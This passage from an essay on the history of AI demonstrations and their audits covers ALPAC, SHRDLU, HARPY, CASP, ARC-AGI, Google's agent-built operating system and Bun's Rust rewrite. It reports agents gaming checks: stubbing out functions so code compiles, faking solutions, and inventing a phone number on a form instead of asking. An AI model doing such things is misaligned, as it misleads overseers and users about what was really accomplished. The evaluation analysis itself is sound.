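Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw because the later systems were translating text that nobody had prepared for them, whereas the 1954 program had been built around its own sentences. Dostert's demonstration had helped raise money for the field, and the committee used it as a reason to cut that funding. Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The report was not solely responsible, because Georgetown's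 own funding had run out in 1963, and projects at two other universities continued into the 1970s.

ALPAC estimated total spending at about $20 million, although Hutchins thinks $12 million or $13 million is closer for American research on translation itself. Some of the money was well spent. ALPAC said the work had produced valuable linguistic knowledge that nobody would otherwise have gained, and Pierce recommended up to $3 million a year for research on language with computers. He wanted it done on a large scale because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive". Georgetown's later systems also went into service at two nuclear research centres. Peter Toma, who had worked on them, later developed Systran, which took little or nothing from the six rules. The US Air Force and the European Commission used Systran for decades.

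### A conversation about toy blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory between 1968 and 1970. A user typed in English, and the program answered questions about coloured blocks on a table and moved them when asked. The blocks, table and robot arm were all simulated on a screen. Winograd said in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002) that the aim at MIT was "to build stuff and see what it did".

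SHRDLU was far more general within its little world than the Georgetown program. Winograd (1973) explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that it stored facts about the scene as short statements, such as that block B1 supports pyramid B2. It represented concepts as small procedures. To clear the top of a block, the program checked whether anything was standing on it, got rid of anything it found and checked again. To pick up one block while holding another, it first had to put down the one in its hand, which meant finding an empty space and moving the hand there.

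The program recorded which goal each action served. When a user asked why it had moved a block, it reported the goal one level up, and when asked how it had done something, it listed the goals one level down. These answers made the program appear to understand its own motives, and the stored goals were, in a limited sense, a record of them.

SHRDLU also used the scene to work out grammar. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", it first treated "the blue pyramid on the block" as one object. It searched the scene for such a pyramid, found none, and tried again with "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination. Many other programs finished analysing a sentence's grammar before interpreting its meaning.

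The result caused great optimism. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that it wasn't obvious at the time that researchers were on the wrong track, and this seems fair. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* went to the US defence department's research agency, soon known as DARPA. It planned more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU, and the first milestone it anticipated was a "Language-Vision-Action Demonstration".

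Winograd himself warned in 1973 that the surface of a program's output can be deceptive, and that some earlier programs had performed impressively because of severe restrictions on what they were meant to understand. His own program, SHRDLU, had only a primitive model of what a speaker was trying to communicate. He gave the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." SHRDLU had no way to judge that "it" means the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, but probably the table if he has asked for the toolbox.

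The published dialogue runs to 44 exchanges, and Winograd wrote that it didn't rely on specially included sentence patterns. But Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, recalled that he had worked through it line by line. If someone asked the program a question outside the dialogue, he said, "there was some probability it would answer it". The two statements are compatible because the grammar was general, but he had tested and repaired the program mainly on that dialogue.

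Other people also had trouble building on it. On *SHRDLU resurrection*, a website about attempts to revive the program, Winograd's first research student, Dave McDonald, recalls that Winograd patched the running version in the rush before his thesis defence and never copied the patches into the source code. The students kept that version going as long as they could, but changes to the laboratory's operating system gradually broke it. Winograd had considered the program's mixture of language processing and planning his main contribution, but *The problem with SHRDLU*, a university lecture slide, says the two were mixed so thoroughly that it was hard to extract lessons for other systems.

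By 1986 Winograd had changed his mind about the whole approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, he and Fernando Flores argued that a program of this kind depends on a programmer who has already decided which objects and properties matter, whereas people understand each other against a background that nobody can write down in full. The blocks world had been small enough to describe completely, so success there couldn't show whether the method would work anywhere else. Winograd told Vendelø that he had come to reject the assumption that human intelligence is basically similar to AI researchers' symbol-processing programs. In a later essay, *Thinking machines*, he found "a larger grain of truth in the criticisms" of AI than in the enthusiasts' predictions. Conversations with Hubert Dreyfus had influenced him, and he moved into the study of how people use computers.

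### Speech recognition and the hidden test

Pierce next criticised speech recognition, in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." He also criticised the field's methods. In his view, a typical researcher was convinced that he could solve the whole problem and built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody gained any sure knowledge. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Pierce also doubted that machines could recognise ordinary speech without something like a native speaker's understanding of it.

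In 1971 DARPA began Speech Understanding Research, a five-year programme to build systems that would use grammar and meaning to make up for unclear sounds. DARPA published numerical targets in advance. A system had to accept connected speech from several cooperative speakers talking into a good microphone in a quiet room. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words and had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences, but the grammar could be artificial and the subject limited.

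HARPY, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets in 1976. A separate program built a single network of about 15,000 states in advance from the permitted grammar, the pronunciations of all the words and rules for how neighbouring sounds blend. Each complete path through the network was one allowed sentence pronounced in one way. HARPY recognised a sentence by finding the path that best matched the recording.

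HARPY cut the sound into short segments and compared each with 98 stored templates. It extended the possible paths one segment at a time and kept only those that scored close to the best. This technique, called beam search, can discard the right sentence if the speaker mumbles at the start, but it avoids examining an enormous number of bad ones.

In the final test HARPY misunderstood 5% of 184 sentences from five speakers. A system from Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) misunderstood 56%, but its task was harder. Dennis Klatt reported in his 1977 review of the programme that HARPY's grammar allowed an average of 33 possible next words, against 196 for BBN's. A six-word sentence therefore had very roughly 33<sup>6</sup>, or 1.3 billion, possibilities under HARPY's grammar and 196<sup>6</sup>, or 57 trillion, under BBN's. DARPA's targets had specified the size of the vocabulary but not how much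 the grammar could restrict the next word.

HARPY met DARPA's requirements, but many people at the agency had wanted more. Users had to keep to sentences in the network, and on the computers of 1976 the program ran many times slower than people talk. DARPA declined to fund a follow-on programme. Accounts of the decision differ, but part of the reason is probably that the agency's new director, George Heilmeier, was sceptical of AI and wanted military applications sooner.

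The techniques were much more successful than the programme. Engineers still use beam search in speech recognition, and it became a standard method for selecting words in machine translation. HARPY also drew on Dragon, an earlier program by James Baker at Carnegie Mellon that represented speech as a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Such models dominated speech recognition from the 1980s until neural networks displaced them around 2010. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, consisted of separate programs that wrote hypotheses to a shared "blackboard", a design engineers later used to interpret sonar signals. Unlike SHRDLU, each of these techniques was simple enough to describe and reuse separately, so other laboratories could adopt them.

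By the mid-1980s many funders were wary of AI, because its researchers had too often promised more than they could deliver. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation to regain funding. *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook Fairness and Machine Learning, describes how he enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create shared collections of speech and judged his programme by results on them.

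This arrangement became known as the common task method. A funder and the researchers agree on a task and a score. A neutral organisation collects the data, gives one part to every laboratory for training and holds the rest back. On the day of the test, each laboratory receives recordings it has never heard, runs its system and returns the transcripts. NIST scores them all with the same software. For whole sentences the usual score is the word error rate,

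(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken,

so a system that gets one word wrong and leaves one out of a 20-word sentence has an error rate of 10%.

Under Wayne's rules, Dostert couldn't have impressed anyone with 60 sentences he had chosen himself, because the people who want the money don't choose the examples. A funder can also compare two laboratories without being a good judge of a performance. The computer scientist Kenneth Church called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", a phrase that echoes Pierce's letter. Church also noted that researchers who had at first objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour to find out quickly which changes helped.

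The new evaluations also made clear how much of a system's performance came from its grammar. Uncertainty about this had undermined HARPY's success. Researchers now reported perplexity, roughly the average number of choices the grammar allowed for the next word. Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system from the late 1980s, got 96% of words right on a DARPA task with a 997-word vocabulary at a perplexity of 20, 94% at a perplexity of 60, and 71% with no grammar.

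A hidden test still measures only what its designers put into it. TIMIT, an early dataset from the DARPA programme, contained ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, with separate parts for training and testing. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70 percent were men, and 578 were white. A good score on TIMIT was weak evidence of how well a system would handle other people's speech, and early recognisers did have large demographic biases.

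Wayne answered Pierce's charge of deceit better than his charge that nobody was doing science. With regular scoring, researchers knew for certain that one method beat another on a given task, which is more than most of Pierce's "mad inventors" knew, but they didn't learn why. Scoring also didn't stop people from making promises. Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* that in the 1990s he and many other speech researchers expected people to be talking naturally with machines within a few years, and that they kept promising it for decades. Natural conversation with machines took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

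### Beating champions

IBM returned to public demonstrations with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. The computer had 480 special chess chips and examined 100 million to 200 million positions a second. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, then used a formula with about 8,000 adjustable features to score the positions it reached. Chess experts helped tune the formula and prepare the openings.

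Deep Blue's win showed that deep search with a good scoring formula was enough to beat the best human player, which many people had thought would require something like human insight. This was a discovery about chess more than about intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had hoped that chess would do for his field what the fruit fly did for genetics. In a review that year, he complained that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

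IBM turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue. IBM says it applied the design to financial modelling and molecular simulation, which is plausible, since those problems also benefit from many processors working in parallel. Chess programs no longer needed special chips by 2006, when Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary personal computer. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero still searched ahead, but it replaced the hand-tuned chess formula with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Researchers had to remove that chess-specific part to get a more general system, and the same method also mastered Go and shogi.

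Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in February 2011. For each clue, it searched a large store of text, collected possible answers and scored them with more than a hundred methods. A statistical model trained on old questions combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right, and Watson pressed the buzzer only when the best estimate was high enough. The televised match followed a research programme in which its developers measured their progress on thousands of past questions.

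IBM then tried to sell Watson to hospitals. The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a system to advise doctors on cancer treatment, then shelved it before it came into regular use. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. Medicine has many difficulties unrelated to AI, such as messy records, but Jeopardy was also an unusually convenient test. IBM's researchers had found that about 95% of its answers were the titles of Wikipedia articles. Choosing a patient's treatment isn't a matter of finding the right title, and there is no collection of 200,000 past patients' cases labelled with the correct treatment.

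Some of Watson's general approach lasted. Like Watson, many current systems search for relevant documents before they answer a question. They then use a language model to read the documents. But researchers had been working on retrieval and question answering in shared NIST evaluations since the 1990s, so it's hard to say how much current systems owe to Watson. The match did make more people aware of the idea.

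### A contest that scientists set

In 2020 a company won a public contest and at the same time solved the scientific problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids alone, which biologists had wanted to do for about fifty years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years.

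John Moult and other scientists started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest for this purpose, in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out, or are about to, but haven't yet published. Teams receive the sequences and send in their predictions before the shapes are published, so they can't choose a flattering example or copy the answer. Independent assessors, who know the teams only by number, then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

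The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one as well as they can and count what percentage of the amino acids fall within a certain distance of their true position. They do this for four distances and take the average:

GDT = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) ÷ 4,

where *P*<sub>1</sub> is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre), *P*<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score about 84. Moult regarded a score of around 90 as roughly comparable to an experimental result.

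For years the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 or below. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a clear improvement. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a largely new design, reached a median of 92.4 across all proteins and 87 on the hardest group.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences in other species. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. One part of a neural network uses these patterns to estimate how each pair of amino acids is related, and another part turns the estimates into positions in space. The system refines its result by feeding it back through the network several times. It also gives each part of the structure a confidence score, so biologists can see which parts are less reliable.

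AlphaFold's contest result was a milestone and excellent publicity for DeepMind, and it also meets most of the conditions for scientific progress. In 2021 the team published the method, the code and ablations of the system's main parts, so other groups could run it on their own proteins. During the contest, Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, used a prediction to work out a structure that his laboratory had been unable to solve for about a decade. By 2022 DeepMind and a European institute had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's leaders shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

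AlphaFold only partly explains protein folding, because it predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't show how the protein gets there. It is also a poor guide to what happens when a single mutation makes a protein unstable. Even so, biologists learned from it that sequences and known structures contain enough information to determine most protein shapes, which nobody had been able to establish before.

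Besides being a blind contest, CASP had advantages that no organiser could give to a contest in general intelligence. A protein usually has one main shape, which an experiment can reveal, so there was little argument about what counted as a right answer. DeepMind could also train its system on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades determining and sharing, largely with public money. CASP made it hard to mislead anyone about progress in the years when there was little, which may have been as valuable as DeepMind's eventual victory.

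### Famous cases and missing ones

These demonstrations are not a random sample, because people remember the ones that ended in triumph or embarrassment. Suppose that out of 100 demonstrations, 10 lead to important advances, 10 fail spectacularly and 80 are forgotten. A history of the famous 20 would suggest that half of all demonstrations succeed, when the true figure is one in ten. The language-vision-action demonstration that MIT planned for 1973 rarely appears in histories of AI, and there must have been many others like it. A fair estimate of the success rate would need a list drawn up before the outcomes were known.

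The effect of the funding is harder to judge. ALPAC thought that research on translation had taught linguists a great deal, but it couldn't say whether they would have learned more, or anything at all, if the same agencies had funded linguistics directly. Perhaps no agency would have paid for linguistics without the promise of translated Russian. Historians can trace how Dostert's demonstration led, by way of Moscow, to a CIA grant in Washington, but they can't know what the CIA would have funded in 1956 if he had waited until his system could translate a page of Russian that he hadn't chosen.

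## Audits of company demonstrations, 2023 to 2026

Léon Dostert chose the sentences that his machine translated in 1954, and fifty years later Hutchins was still working out how the program had translated them. Outsiders now examine company demonstrations within months, sometimes days. In the best-known cases, the system did roughly what the company showed, but the company left out something the audience needed to know.

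### A talking video and a software engineer

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a person draws a duck, plays a game with cups and makes hand gestures, while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. Parmy Olson then reported in Bloomberg that the spoken conversation had never taken place. Google told her that its staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts.

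In the video, Gemini identifies a few silent gestures as a game of rock, paper, scissors. Google's post for developers showed that staff had given it pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that this was a game. Gemini did recognise the gestures, but viewers thought it could follow live video and respond without being prompted. Google released a version of Gemini that could talk about live video in 2025, so the film was a reasonable preview of a product that was more than a year away.

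In March 2024 the startup Cognition presented Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin is a coding agent, a language model set up to plan and carry out long programming tasks with tools such as a browser. In one video it appears to complete a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. A month later, the programmer Carl Brown reviewed the video and found that Devin hadn't produced what the customer asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself.

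Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research laboratory Answer.AI used Devin for a month and published their results in January 2025. Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The researchers couldn't predict which tasks it would succeed at. Once, Devin spent more than a day attempting something that a hosting service didn't support.

Three successes out of 20 is 15%, close to the 13.86% that Cognition had reported for Devin on a benchmark of real software faults. A customer who relied on that score instead of the video would have had about the right expectation. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different. Coding agents have improved greatly since then.

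### The most expensive puzzles in the world

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI, presented o3's scores at the announcement alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

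The weaker setting used 6 samples of the model's output per puzzle, and the stronger one used 1,024. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cost of the stronger setting was undisclosed on the day of the announcement. ARC Prize now estimates that the weaker setting cost $26 a puzzle and the stronger one $4,560, whereas it had paid people about $5. By these estimates, the stronger setting solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

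OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had raised the score. In 2019, Chollet had warned about scores of this kind.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the record-setting preview, which customers could not buy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had adapted it for chat, had not trained it directly on the puzzles, and no longer offered the preview's level of computing. Because several things had changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which of them lowered the score.

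At the same event OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them and that Epoch was withholding some from the company. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

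Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It used a newer set of problems and probably less computing power, so the lower score isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. But when OpenAI announced its own score, the audience didn't know that the company had paid for the exam and had most of the answers. OpenAI's later models have solved famous open problems, for which no answer key existed.

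### Where ARC-AGI stands now

ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles with harder ones, and AI systems have caught up each time. The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* now list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize (2026) reported that when this version launched in March 2026, people scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%.

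In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on these games, depending on the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the foundation's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. Under the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long. The second harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the test instead of $26,000.

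The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is partly right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown, with an older model, how much the harness's memory features matter. But scores have also risen sharply without them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the standard harness and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%.

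According to The Decoder, Chollet holds that companies may use general-purpose settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost, but may not use a harness built for the benchmark. This rule seems fair, and the foundation now publishes both scores. It doesn't treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

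Outsiders can now also study systems that do well on these puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), by the mathematician and AI researcher Simon Frieder, describes a contest entry that runs an open-source model without internet access. Using four modest processors and a limit of twelve hours, it scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The o3 preview got almost exactly the same score on the easier first version, at a cost of $456,000. Frieder attributes the entry's result to many design and training choices that work together, and he identifies them.

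### An operating system for $917

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. Google's launch post on social media, quoted in mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), put the time at 12 hours and the cost at less than $1,000. In a longer blog post, Google (2026) gave the exact cost, $916.92, and the number of calls to its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, 15,314. Google also said that the whole system came from "a single prompt". The system could run a version of the video game Doom.

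Google said one agent split the job into stages, and others planned, wrote and reviewed the code or tried to break it. An auditor agent looked for cheating, such as code that simply prints the answer a test expects. If an agent got stuck, the software shut it down and started a replacement. Google also admitted that the code fell short of what veteran developers would write, and that the system lacked many ordinary features, including floating-point arithmetic.

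Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues audited the claim within the week. They called the phrase "single prompt" misleading, because Google mentions halfway through its post that the prompts contained "many thousands of lines". They asked how specific the prompts were and how many attempts it took to write them.

The auditors took the thousands of lines to be the single prompt. But Google mentions them when describing the agent team, so they may be the agents' standing instructions, with a short request on top. If people wrote thousands of lines about operating systems, they did much of the design themselves. The agents might be able to build other software with the same instructions if the lines are about how to share work. Google says that the team also produced a photo editor and a messaging app, which would support the second reading, but it gives few details. The prompts would show which reading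 is right, but Google hadn't released them.

The auditors also couldn't tell how much people had helped. Google says the final run had "no additional guidance or corrections from a human" but doesn't define what counts as guidance or a correction. Somebody may have approved a step or restarted the run by hand.

Google also did not say how many times it ran the task. It recounts as a funny anecdote that the agents first finished the system suspiciously fast because they were reading records of earlier runs that the staff had forgotten to delete. The team added safeguards and ran the task again. The $916.92 therefore covers only the last of several runs.

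The agents may also have copied existing code, since simple operating systems are a common student project and many are available online. Google itself asked whether the result was "real intelligence or just regurgitation", and responded by giving the agents a different task, to reproduce DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. That was a poor check, since programmers have published many versions of AlphaZero as well. Rabanser and colleagues wanted Google to compare the agents' code with existing systems and search the logs for copying. They add that even without direct copying, patterns memorised in training could make an operating system easier to write than something new.

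Google had published neither the code nor the logs, so no outsider could check this. It offered the same agent team to customers on its $200-a-month plan. A subscriber can have the agents build another operating system and see whether it works, but that won't show how much help the agents had with the first one.

Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for stating the cost, which many companies leave out. They also conclude that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. A reader objected in the comments that this doesn't follow, since the audit had shown how little anyone knew about the run. The objection is reasonable, especially because Google had built a mechanism for replacing stuck agents. The general conclusion is probably true, but the evidence for it comes mostly from better-documented projects.

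### A program that outsiders could check

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and small mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. In May 2026 he used Claude agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. He had as much reason to impress people as Google did. At the top of *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used an Anthropic model before its release.

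Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others, who hadn't seen its working, looked for reasons the translation was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections. The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which up to 64 agents worked through in parallel.

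He also describes what went wrong. The agents interfered with one another's files, so he restricted the commands they could use. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He changed the instructions for the reviewers, and the problem stopped a few hours later. He doesn't claim that the agents worked alone, and he spent most of the 11 days watching them and adjusting the process.

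Bun already had a large set of tests written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new programs. On Linux, the set had 60,624 tests containing more than a million separate checks. The new program passed every test, and Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any. Copying isn't a concern, because the goal was to reproduce an existing program.

Outsiders could check the work themselves. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* reconstructs its stages from the public commit history. After Sumner said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now ran on the new Bun, Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a version that Bun's makers hadn't yet released.

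The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team has fixed them all. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the code worked for developers but failed for users. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The translation cost about $165,000 at list prices, 180 times what Google said its operating system cost.

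Bun is therefore strong evidence that agents can translate a very large program when an expert supervises them and a thorough set of tests already exists. It is much weaker evidence about building something new from a vague request, where nobody has written the tests.

### One long trial, documented

Five of the people who worked on the audit of Google also belong to CRUX, a group of 17 researchers that wants to make such trials more rigorous. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and people judge the result by studying in detail what the agent did. They may step in when the agent gets stuck, as long as they record the intervention.

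Benchmarks may overstate or understate an agent's ability. A task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough to train on, so scores may rise faster than general ability. An agent may also fail a benchmark because a website asked it to prove that it was human, which has nothing to do with the ability being tested.

For their first trial, they asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the general-purpose harness OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the other steps, such as obtaining certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and satisfying Apple's reviewers. After two rehearsals that didn't involve Apple's submission process, the agent made and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

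People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or faults in the researchers' own set-up, such as a crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers suspect it may have done this because they had told it that this was a test. The finished app has a sound switch that doesn't work.

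The trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. The agent spent most of the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to monitor the submission, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. A spammer whose agent checked less often could therefore submit apps for very little. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

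A benchmark would have recorded a pass and probably missed the phone number, as Apple's reviewers did. It also couldn't have included those reviewers. But a single trial can't establish how often the agent would succeed, or whether another model would do better. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that luck could affect the result of a run more than the choice of agent does. Apple also raised no objections, so the trial didn't show how the agent would have answered one.

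Some researchers ask evaluators to say in advance what they are measuring, and trace much of the disagreement about earlier trials to a failure to do so. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but users complained that without extra setup it failed on "hello world", a program that only prints a short message. The project was an impressive test of whether agents can keep working productively, but the compiler was a poor product, and people argued because some were judging the test and others the product.

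### What turns a demonstration into evidence

The number of attempts behind a demonstration can matter more than its result. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time and another succeeds 90% of the time. If the first agent's makers try 20 times and show their best run, they have an 88% chance of showing a success (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>), while the other agent's makers have a 90% chance with one try. An audience that sees only a success can hardly tell the agents apart, but if it knows that each had a single attempt, it also knows that the better agent was nine times as likely to succeed. Failed runs also raise the cost of each success. At $917 a run, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time costs about $9,170 per success.

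Selection can skew results even when nobody intends it. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at its highest reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. The first answers returned tended to be for the easy puzzles. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, and ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard. Companies can also choose who tries a model early. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but complains that enthusiasts got early access and sceptics did not.

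A demonstration may succeed only because a person helped, so a report that mentions only the success can be accurate but misleading. In one trial that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and faked their solutions when working alone, but one succeeded with a person guiding it.

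The cost should also include staff time. The CRUX team spent eight hours setting up its agent before the trial began, which is a lot for someone who wants to submit one app but negligible if spread over a thousand.

Other people can use published logs to find what the makers of a demonstration missed. The makers will miss things because a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Kapoor and colleagues published their logs for this reason.

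A comparison system helps show which component produced a result. Google says that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, couldn't build the operating system, but doesn't say how many attempts it was given. An ablation that ran the new model as a single agent instead of a team would have been more useful. ARC Prize came close to this when it ran Astra in two harnesses. It had also tested about 500 members of the public on its games.

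The translation of Bun took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. That isn't outlandish, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a rewrite that a team expects to take nine months can take more than two years. Nobody has translated Bun by hand, so his figure remains a guess. But even if he has overestimated the human work tenfold, one engineer would still have needed more than three months.

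## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026: solved problems as company milestones

Anyone with a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, whereas outsiders can't check how Google's agents built their operating system. If the check succeeds, the theorem is true, regardless of how many attempts failed first or how much help the machine had, but those details still affect what the proof implies about AI. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, whether the result is true is therefore a separate question from what it teaches about mathematics or the model.

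AI researchers have long wanted this kind of milestone. Boston Review recounts that in the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that computers would match people at mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within a decade. AI companies now see mathematics as the purest form of reasoning. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, they have committed extraordinary resources to the idea that mechanical theorem proving is key to reasoning in general. This idea assumes that whatever makes a machine good at one task will help with the others, which is the premise Dreyfus thought people left out. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check the answers.

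### From the Olympiad to the Erdős problems

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American reported that it worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without the internet or mathematical software. Three former medallists gave its proofs 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's system got the same score, and only 26 of the 630 students did better. An interviewer from the investment firm Sequoia Capital called the gold "one of the most important milestones" in the AI race in *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

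The Olympiad is a fairly good test because people outside the AI companies choose the problems and everyone knows there are six. But the result revealed little about how OpenAI's model worked. The Decoder reported complaints that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs, leaving experts unable to judge whether its skill would carry over to other fields.

That October, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found already published papers containing the solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

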